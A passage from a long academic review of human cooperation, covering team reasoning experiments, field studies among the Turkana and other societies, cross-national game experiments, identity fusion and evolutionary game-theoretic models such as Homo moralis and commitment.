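If people reason as a team because they identify with a group, those who identify more strongly should more often choose what a team reasoner would choose. Thom, Afzal and Gold tested this in two experiments with card games (*Testing team reasoning*, 2022). They measured identification by asking people to choose the pair of overlapping circles that best described their relationship with their partner.

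The first experiment involved 632 British and American students online. To encourage half of them to think as "we", the researchers paired people of the same nationality with similar political preferences, gave them a text full of words such as "we" and "our", and had each pair share a lottery that could triple their winnings. These steps did not detectably increase identification. In both groups, an average of about 4.9 out of 10 choices were consistent with team reasoning. But across both groups, students who felt closer to their partner made slightly more of these choices (correlation 0.18).

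In the second experiment, the researchers created a large difference in closeness by asking 220 people to come to a London laboratory with a friend, then pairing them with either that friend or a stranger. Friends felt much closer, averaging 4.5 on the circle scale to strangers' 2.2. Yet friends made on average 10.0 of their 20 choices as team reasoning recommends, and strangers made 9.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Closeness was correlated with team reasoning among strangers (0.25) but not among friends (0.07).

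Friends' choices instead followed what they thought their partner was trying to do. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends relied on their knowledge of each other, while strangers who identified with their partner reasoned as a team. Yet friends matched on an average of 4.6 questions, compared with 5.2 for strangers, and were no better at judging their partner's approach.

When the researchers sorted people by their whole pattern of choices, 46 per cent of strangers and 21 per cent of friends fell into the team-reasoning group. This contrast is tentative, because the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the other results, and friends and strangers made similar numbers of team choices on average. People in the team-reasoning group also felt no closer to their partners than the others did. The evidence that the two correlations differ is borderline.

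The card game can also be used to distinguish team reasoning from picking the odd one out. With cards worth 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1, two players who both pick a nine match half the time, so they average 4.5. They would average 3.3 if both picked a ten and earn 1 if both picked the unique card. In the lab, people who picked a nine had an average closeness score of 4.0, compared with 3.3 for those who picked a ten and 2.9 for those who picked the 1. The link between closeness and coordination therefore does not come simply from a taste for unusual cards.

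These results do not show that identification causes team reasoning. The attempt to increase identification failed online, and the increase in closeness between friends did not change how often people made team choices. The measure may partly explain this. In Tajfel and Turner's account, old friends deal with each other as individuals, so they can feel very close without seeing themselves as a team. Their score would then reflect affection more than social identity.

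### Why join a team?

In 2018 the philosopher Katharine Browne raised an objection that applies even if people do reason as teams. Members of a team can use team reasoning to decide what to do, but it does not give an individual a reason to become a member.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a person can recognise, as an individual, that a group could achieve outcomes they prefer to anything they could achieve alone. This is a good reason to join a team in Hi-Lo, where members never have to give anything up for it, but a poor one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a person would do even better by staying out while their partner joined.

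Bacharach and Sugden both deny that joining a group needs this kind of justification. For Bacharach, identifying with a group is a psychological process that people don't choose, just as they don't choose to see the goblet in the picture that can look like either a goblet or two faces. For Sugden, joining is a choice, but not one that can be assessed by instrumental rationality. Instrumental rationality concerns the best means to an agent's goals, so it can't be used to decide whose goals should count until someone has specified who the agent is.

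Gold and Colman add that individual reasoning also depends on an assumption about who the agent is. Someone who saves for old age gives up money today to benefit a later self. Decision theorists usually treat the whole person as the agent, but they could treat each moment of that person's life as a separate agent with its own preferences. Instrumental rationality cannot determine which is correct, because it presupposes an agent. Gold and Colman conclude that any argument for joining a team will probably have to be moral.

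This reply shows that team reasoning is no worse than the standard theory in this respect, but it also means that team reasoning makes Hi uniquely rational only for players who identify with the pair and know that their partner does too. For anyone else, it replaces the question of why to expect the partner to choose Hi with the question of why to expect the partner to identify with the pair.

### Is team reasoning a special kind of preference?

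Most theorists of team reasoning think that no believable change in players' preferences could make Hi the only solution. The philosopher Hein Duijf (2021) disagrees in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, but he first proves them right about three well-known kinds of preference. Both players choosing Lo remains an equilibrium if they dislike inequality, if they repay kindness with kindness, or if they give any fixed weights to their own and others' payoffs that leave Hi an equilibrium.

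Duijf then describes a preference that does remove the Lo equilibrium. Suppose that people care about taking part in good group actions as well as about their own payoff. They value an outcome at

γ × own payoff + δ × the best result the group could have reached, given the player's own choice,

where γ and δ are the weights they give to the two concerns. The best result the pair can reach is 2 if the player chooses Hi and 1 if the player chooses Lo. With γ = 1 and δ = 2, a player values the four outcomes as follows.

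| | Partner chooses Hi | Partner chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Hi** | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Player chooses Lo** | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Hi is now better whatever the partner does, so both choosing Hi is the only equilibrium. The same is true whenever δ is greater than γ. Duijf concludes that team reasoning can be seen as a kind of payoff transformation, in which the players' preferences change but each still reasons as an individual.

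A defender of team reasoning can reply that this preference builds the team's point of view into the payoffs. The player has to work out what would be best for the group and their own part in it, which is most of what a team reasoner does. The preference is also unusual because it distinguishes between materially identical outcomes. Nobody earns anything when the players' choices differ, but in the table the player values that result at 4 after choosing Hi and 2 after choosing Lo. Duijf accepts that the preference is unorthodox and hopes it will connect the two theories rather than make team reasoning unnecessary.

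The two theories also differ on what a player should do when they doubt that the partner will choose Hi. A player with the preferences in the table would choose Hi even if the partner was certain to choose Lo, which would leave both with nothing. In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner in that position would choose Lo, so that both earn 1. Duijf's version has the advantage that people can weigh their part in the group's action against what they would lose by doing it. It implies that people will be less willing to do their part as that loss grows, even if they still see the problem as "ours".

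## Evidence from societies and countries

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or volunteers recruited online, and many of their groups lasted less than an hour. Researchers have therefore used similar games and questions to study herders, athletes, fighters and the populations of whole countries, for whom belonging to a group has lasting consequences.

### Games in fifteen small-scale societies

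In 2005 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Their main test was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. After a refusal, both get nothing. Players were anonymous members of the same community and played once, for at least a day's wage. A selfish second player should accept anything above zero, so a selfish proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing.

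Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to nearly 60 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent. The Machiguenga accepted almost every low offer, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half the money.

Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what individuals offered. Two features of their societies, how much people bought and sold in markets and how much their livelihood depended on cooperation outside the family, together explained about half of the variation in average offers. Whale hunters, for example, need large crews and divide each catch by strict rules, whereas Machiguenga families provide for themselves. In New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, which may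 be why people there refused generous offers.

Strategic theorists can say that people brought habits to the game that benefit them in daily life. Generous offers can be profitable where people refuse low ones, but in most of the societies proposers offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most on average. Social-cognitive theorists can say that players recognised a local custom and followed its norms. Orma herders in Kenya, for example, nicknamed the public goods game after *harambee*, the village collections that pay for schools and roads.

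The results fit both readings, and they come from only 15 societies that differ in many other ways. Henrich and colleagues did not compare insiders with outsiders. Their study is strong evidence that people learn how to cooperate from the society around them, but it provides little evidence on whether they cooperate because they feel part of a "we".

### Punishment among the Turkana

The Turkana raids that Richerson cites against Pinker are a harder test, because a raider risks his life. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd collected accounts of 88 recent raids. Most raiders were neither relatives nor everyday companions of one another. According to *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), the researchers interviewed 118 men. At least one man deserted before the fighting in 43 per cent of raids, and in 45 per cent someone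 behaved badly enough during the raid to deserve punishment. The community usually tied the offender to a tree and beat him, and could also fine him.

In a raiding party of several hundred men, one or two desertions would still mean that nearly everyone stayed. But Mathew and Boyd had no comparison group of raiders who faced no punishment, so they could not measure how many men would have stayed anyway. Mathew recruited nomadic herders while they were visiting a town near the ethnic border, because the risk of raids made it too dangerous to work in their settlements (*Supporting Information*). The evidence consists of men's recollections from an area where raiding was a constant threat.

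Punishing a coward takes effort and may provoke revenge, so each man would do better to leave it to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (Mathew, 2017) reports how Turkana adults responded to stories about a warrior who sees another man act as a coward. They disapproved of the warrior more if he did nothing than if he punished the coward appropriately, and even more if he punished too harshly or beat an innocent man.

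The Turkana also thought it wrong for a man to punish alone without consulting others. The right to punish cowards belongs to their age mates, men born within four to seven years of each other who herd and raid together. This fits Guala's argument that small societies coordinate harsh punishment. Krasnow and colleagues questioned whether people punish those who fail to punish, and the Turkana evidence only partly answers them. Mathew's participants disapproved of men who failed to punish, but nobody reported a real case of the Turkana directly punishing one.

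*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* notes that following a norm can be in a person's own interest when the community punishes those who break it. This can apply to raiders when their community punishes deserters. Raiders also stand to gain livestock, and *Intergroup conflict* cites Mathew's work on how the Turkana persuade reluctant men by promising them an attractive share of the spoils. Fear of punishment and the prospect of profit could explain much of the cooperation without any sense of "we", although the disapproval of men who let cowards off suggests that many Turkana also care about the norm itself.

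### Cultural similarity and help for strangers

If competition between cultural groups shaped people's norms, those norms should favour strangers from culturally similar groups. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction among the Turkana and three neighbouring peoples, the Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture, water and livestock. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 norms about matters such as marriage, theft and raiding.

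For each norm, the researchers calculated *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all variation that lies between two groups. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another group of the same size agree with a norm. Overall agreement is 60 per cent, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group differs from the overall figure by 0.2, so the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04, and *F*<sub>ST</sub> is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. The average *F*<sub>ST</sub> over all the norms was at most 0.06 between clans or territorial sections of the same people, and between 0.09 and 0.22 between peoples. For comparison, Handley and Mathew cite a genetic study of 27 adjacent groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest value was 0.002.

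Participants then judged 16 stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the character's own clan, to another clan of the same people or to another people. As *F*<sub>ST</sub> rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would approve of cooperating fell by nearly half. Geographic distance had no clear effect of its own. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best. Handley and Mathew see this as a sign of competition between groups, since raids help determine who gets animals and land.

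The test is weaker than these figures make it look. Geographic distance and cultural difference were highly correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate. Most participants who judged help for "another people" also did not learn which people it was, so the researchers assigned them all the same average *F*<sub>ST</sub>. The analysis therefore mostly compares cooperation within a people with cooperation between peoples, and nearly every theory predicts that people will favour their own group.

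The one case in which the researchers named another people does not fit the prediction. Rendille participants approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, so they need the Samburu's friendship. This strategic need seems to have outweighed cultural similarity.

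Handley and Mathew also argue that norms designed for individual benefit would forbid raids on neighbouring peoples. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men, yet the norms protect the livestock of nearly a million fellow Turkana and encourage theft from everyone else. But a truce works only if both sides keep it, so the lack of one may result from a social dilemma between groups. The study also measured what people approve of, which may differ from what they do.

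### Compatriots and strangers

In 2021 the psychologist Angelo Romano and colleagues published an experiment in which 18,411 people in 42 countries played a Prisoner's Dilemma with compatriots, foreigners and people of unknown nationality. On average, participants cooperated more with compatriots. Overall cooperation varied widely between countries, but the preference for compatriots was similar in size across them.

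Individuals differed widely around this average. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, reanalysed the data and found that 48 per cent of people cooperated more with compatriots, 32 per cent cooperated more with others and 20 per cent treated both alike. Some of the 32 per cent may reflect chance, because someone choosing at random would rarely treat both groups exactly alike, but a preference for compatriots is still far from universal.

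Nationality also brings stereotypes and shared laws. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, avoided these by creating new groups with a colour-identification task. They then had members of different groups compete for a bonus, which made the groups matter more than ordinary minimal groups do. The 1,850 participants, recruited online, each made 58 decisions about whether to give up some of their own earnings to increase another person's by more.

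Favouritism appeared in every country. The odds of a generous choice were 4.6 times as high for insiders as for outsiders. For example, someone who was generous to outsiders 20 per cent of the time would be generous to insiders 53 per cent of the time. Overall, people who cared more about others' payoffs showed more favouritism, although in some countries they showed less. Favouritism thus seems to consist largely of generous people directing their generosity towards insiders.

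Participants' webcams also recorded where they looked. In 53 per cent of decisions, participants never looked at their partner's group, although it was on the screen. Overall, they looked at it more often than at a meaningless number beside it, so they knew it was relevant. Participants looked at the group more often if they identified strongly with their own team, liked it more than the other team or expected others to look.

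After the main task, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to know the next recipient's group. The 55 per cent who said yes gave members of their own group about 10 points more out of 100 than they gave outsiders. Those who said no showed no clear favouritism, even when they learned the group anyway.

The attention data suggest that some people look for information about group membership so that they can use it, while many ignore it, whereas choices alone might suggest that most people discriminate a little. The link with identification supports social identity theory, but the link with what people expected others to do fits an explanation based on beliefs. People did not devote a larger share of their attention to insiders' earnings, although they might have if they cared more about them.

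Comparisons between the 20 countries are less informative. Favouritism was stronger where governments were less effective, as we would expect if people rely on their group when they cannot rely on the state. But it was also stronger in more individualistic countries, whereas the researchers had predicted the opposite based on people's concern for reputation. All participants received instructions in English and payments of the same size, so language and the local value of money could explain some of the differences.

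### Changing teams and unwanted identities

People change groups, so researchers can test whether old loyalties still affect cooperation. Imada, Kopilovitch and Zultan (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism in cooperation in a dynamic intergroup context*, studied 49 players from six professional women's volleyball teams in Israel. Before each of seven league matches, players made investment decisions with anonymous partners, knowing only the partner's team. Each player in a pair had 120 shekels, and every shekel invested paid 0.75 to both, so investing cost the investor a quarter of the amount but raised the pair's total. The players had also rated how close they felt to each team on a seven-point scale of overlapping circles.

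| Partner's team | Average closeness | Average investment (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Current team | 6.3 | 100 |
| Former team | 3.6 | 63 |
| Team she had never played for | 2.0 | 62 |

Players still felt closer to their former teams than to other teams, but they did not invest more with them. Imada and colleagues regard this as evidence against social identity theory. Favouritism also disappears under unilateral knowledge, and here too the partner did not know that the player had once belonged to her team. However, players may have left teams whose members they already disliked, which would hide any lasting loyalty.

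Players invested about as much with the next day's opponents (60 shekels) as with other rival teams (63), so an imminent match did not make them noticeably less cooperative. National-team players invested more with their own teammates when more of those teammates also played for the national team. They did not invest more with rival teams that had many national players, which suggests that a second shared identity strengthened an existing bond but did not create a new one.

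Sometimes people treat their own group no better than another. Espín, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, studied 194 young adults at 14 centres of a Spanish mentoring programme for people at risk of social exclusion. Each played one Prisoner's Dilemma with someone from their own centre and one with someone from a different centre. On average, participants did not favour their own centre. Two-thirds made the same choice both times, and the rest split evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

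This average combines two opposite patterns. Of the participants, 112 had grown up in care, which carries a stigma in Spain, and 82 had not. The researchers estimate that newcomers who had grown up in care favoured other centres, while other newcomers favoured their own. Participants from both backgrounds favoured their own centre less when more of the people in the room had grown up in care, although those people were no less cooperative than the others.

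Members of a stigmatised group seem to have shared the wider society's low opinion of it. This is a problem for any theory that expects people to favour their own group, but less so for Tajfel and Turner's, which allows that members of low-status groups may distance themselves from their group. The result could also arise if everyone expected people from care to cooperate less. Espín and colleagues did not measure expectations or group identification, partly because asking about the stigma would have drawn attention to it.

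Participants who had grown up in care favoured their own centre more the longer they had been there, while other participants favoured it less. The second trend may reflect competition for the same jobs. But the researchers compared people at different stages rather than following them over time, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

### Competing harder with one's own group

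A person who cares more about compatriots should be less willing to take their money. Romano, Gross and De Dreu tested this with a contest between an attacker and a defender, who each start with 10 units and secretly decide how much to spend. Both lose what they spend, and an attacker who spends more than the defender takes everything the defender has left. For example, an attacker who spends 5 against a defender who spends 3 finishes with 12 and leaves the defender with nothing. If neither had spent anything, both would have kept 10.

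In contests among 12,863 people in 51 countries, participants spent about 0.35 units more on attack and 0.28 more on defence when facing a compatriot than when facing a foreigner or stranger. The difference was in the same direction in every country. The researchers had expected gentler contests between compatriots. Biologists call a similar pattern in other animals the "nasty neighbour" effect. In a study of ethnic groups in Kenya, only the increase in defence was statistically clear.

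Favouritism and nastiness towards compatriots can coexist. Four hundred British participants played both the contest and a trust game. In the trust game, they trusted compatriots with more money and returned more to them, but in the contest they also spent more on attacking them. People who identified more strongly with their country showed more favouritism in the trust game but were no less aggressive in the contest. Participants who saw compatriots as rivals for scarce resources were more aggressive towards them.

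Romano and colleagues say that neither social identity theory nor bounded generalized reciprocity predicts this combination. It makes more sense if people both depend on their neighbours and compete with them for jobs, status and land. But the effect is small, about 3 per cent of the starting money. In an experiment with artificial groups, participants attacked insiders more harshly than outsiders when the target was a low earner, but did the reverse when the target was a high earner. The effect disappeared when people chose whether to compete against a political ally or an opponent.

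These results rule out the simplest preference-based explanation, that people always give more weight to their own group's welfare. They are weaker evidence against the idea that identity affects cooperation, since identification did predict trust.

### Identity fusion

The strongest claims for the influence of identity outside the laboratory concern people who are willing to die for a group. The psychologist William Swann and colleagues call a feeling of oneness with a group "identity fusion" when the personal self remains strong. Fused people see one another as something like family, whereas depersonalization makes members seem interchangeable. Researchers often measure fusion by showing people pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for the group. They count people as fused if they choose the picture in which the group's circle completely contains their own. In hypothetical dilemmas,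 Spaniards who were fused with Spain were much more likely than other Spaniards to say they would die to save their compatriots.

In 2014 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and others published a survey of 179 members of Libya's revolutionary battalions, carried out during the 2011 uprising. Almost all were fused with both their family and their battalion. When asked which group they were most fused with, 45 per cent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 per cent of those in support roles. Whitehouse argues that sharing painful or frightening experiences produces such bonds.

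These men had taken real risks, which makes the survey more persuasive than answers to hypothetical dilemmas. But the men reported their own fusion, and they did so after they had joined. Combat may have strengthened their bonds, or those with the strongest bonds may have volunteered for the front. The survey also could not include men who had died and did not compare fighters with men who had fled.

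Fighters also depend on their comrades to stay alive, and those comrades would know if they ran. Among the Turkana, a raider's age mates accompany him, see how he behaves and may beat him for cowardice. Because attachment, reputation and sanctions usually occur together in such groups, field researchers cannot tell how much each contributes to cooperation. They could learn more by measuring recruits' fusion before they face danger, assigning them to units at random and recording what they later do. Even then, units that form stronger bonds might also watch their members more closely.

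## Whether the two explanations compete

Some biologists think researchers need not choose between strategic and social-cognitive explanations. Others have argued that one of the two explains nothing, or that one follows from the other.

### A division of labour

Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, hold that understanding a behaviour takes both a proximate and an ultimate explanation, and that some work on cooperation has run the two together. Their distinction suggests a simple way to end the dispute:

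1. What produces a behaviour and why selection favoured it are different questions, so an answer to one cannot contradict an answer to the other.
2. Strategic accounts explain why selection favoured cooperation.
3. Social-cognitive accounts explain what makes people cooperate.
4. The two accounts therefore do not compete.

The argument corrects the common mistake of inferring from "selfish" genes that people have selfish motives. Caporael and colleagues make a similar point about returns in general. Plane crashes bring money to the relatives of the dead more reliably than cooperation brings a favour in return, but nobody thinks the money causes the crashes. This comparison works against inferring a motive from a reward, but less well against evolutionary explanations, because past rewards can affect which traits survive, while insurance payments do not make later crashes more likely.

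However, each side makes claims of both kinds.

| | What makes people cooperate | Why the capacity evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | They expect something back or care about their reputation | Cooperation brought enough back to individuals or their genes |
| Social-cognitive | They see themselves as part of a "we" and value its members' welfare | People who were good at belonging to a group survived |

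A game-theoretic explanation of how cooperation evolved is compatible with a social-cognitive explanation of people's motives. For example, people may have evolved sincere loyalty because loyal people received more help. But the two approaches can conflict when both try to explain motives. They disagree over whether people favour insiders because they expect repayment or because they value cooperating with them for its own sake. They conflict less over evolution, because the claim that good group members survived is also a claim about benefits to individuals.

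The two questions are also less independent than the argument assumes. Potochnik's *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games* discusses an example from the biologist Joan Roughgarden in which two birds share a nest. If one guards the nest while the other forages, the guard gets 4 and the forager, who faces more risk from predators, gets 2. If both guard, they get 1 each, and if both forage, they get nothing. When each bird inherits a fixed behaviour, selection leads to pairs in which one bird always guards and the other always forages. Birds that can signal, threaten or bargain might instead take turns and average 3 each. In that case, the ability to negotiate evolves, and a biologist who modelled only inherited guarding and foraging would predict the wrong behaviour.

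Potochnik accepts that models can leave out learning to isolate the effect of selection, but argues that a model's success without learning doesn't show that learning is unimportant. The mechanism behind a behavior can affect whether it evolves. In André and Nolfi's simulated robots, reciprocity evolved only when it took very few mutations to build. A theorist therefore has to know something about how minds work before working out which kinds of cooperation selection could have produced.

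### Payoffs that fit any choice

A more hostile argument is that the strategic explanation of human choices has no content:

1. According to the strategic explanation, people choose whatever gives them the most utility.
2. Economists infer people's utility from their choices.
3. Every choice therefore maximises utility, including a gift to a stranger.
4. An explanation that fits every possible choice explains none of them.

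Economists call this way of inferring preferences "revealed preference". Caporael and colleagues see a double meaning in the name, because the choice supposedly reveals the preference while the theorist claims revealed knowledge of its inner cause. If someone picks a dominated option, the theorist must assume that a hidden reward, such as a warm feeling, made it the better option.

Revealed preference does rule out inconsistent choices. Caporael and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by David Grether and Charles Plott in which people chose inconsistently. One gamble gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. Another gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. People preferred the first gamble but would pay more to play the second, so no single ranking fits both answers. A theorist can restore consistency by letting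 preferences depend on how the experimenter asks, but each such addition lets the theory fit more possible choices.

The economist Ken Binmore has defended the standard approach by arguing that saying people maximise utility means only that they choose consistently, whatever they care about. On his view, payoffs are not supposed to explain choices in this way. As Gold recounts, Binmore argues that if rational people cooperate in what looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma, they are really playing another game. The amounts of money form a Prisoner's Dilemma but the payoffs that govern their choices do not, so the theorist must first find the right game. Gold replies that this assumes the individual is the one choosing. People who think as a team may have individual payoffs that form a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma, but act on the team's payoffs instead.

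In *Team agency and conditional games*, Hofmeyr and Ross (2019) extend the descriptive view to teams. They think economists should model how people act for a group and leave psychologists to discover the mechanism, which often involves no conscious reasoning.

Binmore's defence answers the charge of emptiness, but if payoffs merely describe choices, a utility function that fits a gift is no evidence that the giver was self-interested. The strategic account therefore needs returns that researchers can measure without looking at the choice, such as money, food or offspring. Claims about those returns can be wrong. For example, doubling the return on gifts did not increase giving in the experiment by Struwe and colleagues, whereas a higher chance of meeting again did increase cooperation among experienced players.

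Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, also proposed testing whether a utility function is more than a tautology by checking whether it predicts behaviour in new situations. He thought theories of social preferences had failed this test. In his own experiments with two-stage ultimatum games, no preference that depended only on the two players' money could fit the results. He attributed newcomers' generosity to norms they had learned in the repeated games of everyday life. The Orma herders nicknamed the public goods game after their village collections, where neighbours enforce contributions, although nobody enforced them in the game. If Binmore is right, people should give less as they learn how the laboratory differs from everyday life.

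Giving does usually decline in public goods games. But Kölle and colleagues later came close to meeting Binmore's demand by showing that a single choice in a one-off game predicted who would cooperate in repeated games. Groups of prosocial players also kept cooperating after many games with new partners, whereas Binmore would have expected their cooperation to fade with experience.

Correctly predicting people's choices may still not reveal their motives. Caporael and colleagues point out that a tit-for-tat player makes exactly the same choices as one who defects only when the partner has earned more points in total. The first rule is based on returning favours and the second on equality, so to tell the motives apart, researchers need a situation in which the rules lead to different choices.

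Theorists can misuse identity, like utility, to explain any result after the fact. Caporael and colleagues blamed a lack of shared identity for the disappointing rate of giving in the "super-simple" game, but they had not measured identity and could equally have credited a higher rate to a sense of belonging. Their two-group experiment was a fairer test because changing who benefited could show that identity was not responsible, and the results did partly count against the identity explanation. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring attachment before anyone played.

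### Motives that evolve

If motives evolve, theorists may be able to derive social motives from a strategic model. Motives affect people's choices, and those choices affect how many children they have or how many others copy them. Motives that increase these numbers should therefore spread, and theorists can try to calculate which ones will last. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In these models, individuals do whatever best satisfies their motives, but their reproductive success depends only on material payoffs. Someone who values fairness may enjoy an equal division, but the enjoyment itself does not give them more descendants.

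Selfish individuals aim directly at the payoffs that count, so they generally win if partners meet at random and nobody can tell what anyone else's motives are. Other motives usually last only if at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, model individuals who can read each other's motives. Each individual gives a weight δ to its partner's payoff and 1 − δ to its own. Suppose two cooperators get 4.5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its cooperating partner gets 0. With a cooperating partner, cooperating is worth 4.5 and defecting 5 − 5δ, so an individual cooperates if δ exceeds 0.1. With a defecting partner, cooperating is worth 5δ and defecting 1, so δ must exceed 0.2.

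An individual with a δ of 0.15 will therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Two such individuals can earn 4.5 each, while a selfish individual who meets one of them earns only 1. In the researchers' simulations, cooperation evolved in a randomly mixing population when two cooperators each earned more than 4 and a lone defector earned 5. They stress that recognising others' motives is crucial. If motives were hidden, a selfish individual could pass as a conditional cooperator and earn 5.

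### Commitment

In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) say they think theorists have started from the wrong game. They want to explain instead why people carry out promises and threats when doing so no longer benefits them, and they use games in which one player moves after the other. In their version of the trust game, the first player has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to the second player, who receives 6 and decides how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first player keeps the money and they finish with 3 and 0 euros. If the first player knows that the second would feel too guilty to return less than 4, the first player sends the money and they finish with 4 and 2.

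The second player gives up 4 euros by returning the money, but someone who returns it ends up 2 euros better off than a selfish person. This holds even if the two players are unrelated and never meet again. Akdeniz and van Veelen take the idea from the economist Robert Frank, who argued in the 1980s that moral feelings help people commit themselves.

Anger can also work as a commitment. When two players divide 4 euros in whole euros in the ultimatum game, a selfish responder gets at most 1, while a responder known to reject anything below 2 gets 2. Commitment can therefore explain vengefulness as well as honesty, whereas models based on the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly explain willingness to help. But if proposers can choose their partners, they will avoid people with a reputation for rejecting offers.

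Akdeniz and van Veelen also suggest why humans cooperate more than other apes. Hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to others in their group as chimpanzees are, and humans do not meet the same partners more often. But humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, so they more often depend on what someone else will choose later.

The argument requires others to recognise who is committed. Otherwise, a person who only seems honest would receive the 6 euros and keep them all. Binmore calls the belief that people can reliably read each other's dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and remarks that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge this problem but set it aside, because they think people's behaviour shows that evolution somehow solved it.

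That conclusion is premature, since people may reject low offers for other reasons. Responders who would reject low offers lose very little when hardly anyone makes them, so selection against rejecting them is weak. Binmore notes that evolution in the ultimatum game can easily settle on an outcome in which responders don't accept every offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that such models produce offers as high as those in laboratories only if selection is very weak or mutation is unrealistically frequent. This is a good objection to one alternative explanation, but it does not show how honest people could prove their honesty.

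### *Homo moralis*

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assume that individuals can't see each other's motives but meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. This can happen because people interact with relatives, or with others who learned their values from the same source. The index σ measures this tendency and is 0 when partners meet at random and 1/2 for siblings.

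Alger and Weibull found that selection favours a type they call *Homo moralis*, who values making choice *x* when the partner makes choice *y* at

(1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from choosing *x* against *y*, and κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first part is what the player earns, and the second is what the player would earn if the partner made the same choice. A player with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only in ways one could want everyone to act.

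The table applies the formula to the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, for a player with κ = 1/2.

| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Actual payoff | Payoff if both chose alike | Value to the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperation is better whatever the partner does. The same is true for any κ above 1/3, which is once again *c*/*b*.

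The degree of morality that evolves equals σ. Members of a rare new type meet each other with probability σ and meet the established type the rest of the time. If they all choose *x* while the established type chooses *y*, their average payoff is (1 − σ) × π(*x*, *y*) + σ × π(*x*, *x*), which is the formula above with κ = σ. When the established type's choice already maximises this average, newcomers cannot do better by choosing differently. For siblings playing the donation game, the result agrees with Hamilton's rule.

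Selfishness can survive a small amount of such matching if it leads to the same behaviour as slight morality. Alger and Weibull give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7 for a lone defector, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for a lone cooperator. *Homo moralis* always defects if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. Between these values it cooperates some of the time, with probability 2/3 when κ = 1/2. When σ is below 1/4, selfish and slightly moral individuals all defect, so selection favours neither.

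*Homo moralis* can also solve the Hi-Lo game, which ordinary altruists cannot. Against a partner who chooses Lo, choosing Lo is worth 1 and choosing Hi is worth 2κ, where κ is the player's degree of morality. A player with κ above 1/2 therefore chooses Hi whatever the partner does, so both choosing Lo is no longer an equilibrium. But selection would produce that much morality only if individuals met their own type more often than siblings do. *Homo moralis* also differs from a team reasoner because it imagines everyone making the same choice, whereas a team can give its members different tasks.

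*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair the result. The result also fails if players can settle on equilibria where they choose at random or where partners choose differently. If random choices are possible, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which leaves the Hi-Lo problem unsolved.

### How team reasoning could evolve

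In 2017 the economist Jonathan Newton studied the evolution of the ability to form shared intentions, which lets people change their choices together when both will gain. Suppose everyone in a population hunts hare and earns 2. When two individuals with this ability meet, they can hunt stag together and earn 3 each, and they can still hunt hare with everyone else. They therefore never do worse than the others and sometimes do better. Newton found that in many games the ability can spread from a few individuals even if partners meet at random and groups do not compete. The model still assumes that the two can recognise that they can act together and then carry out the plan. Of these models, it comes closest to deriving the joint agency that Tomasello describes.

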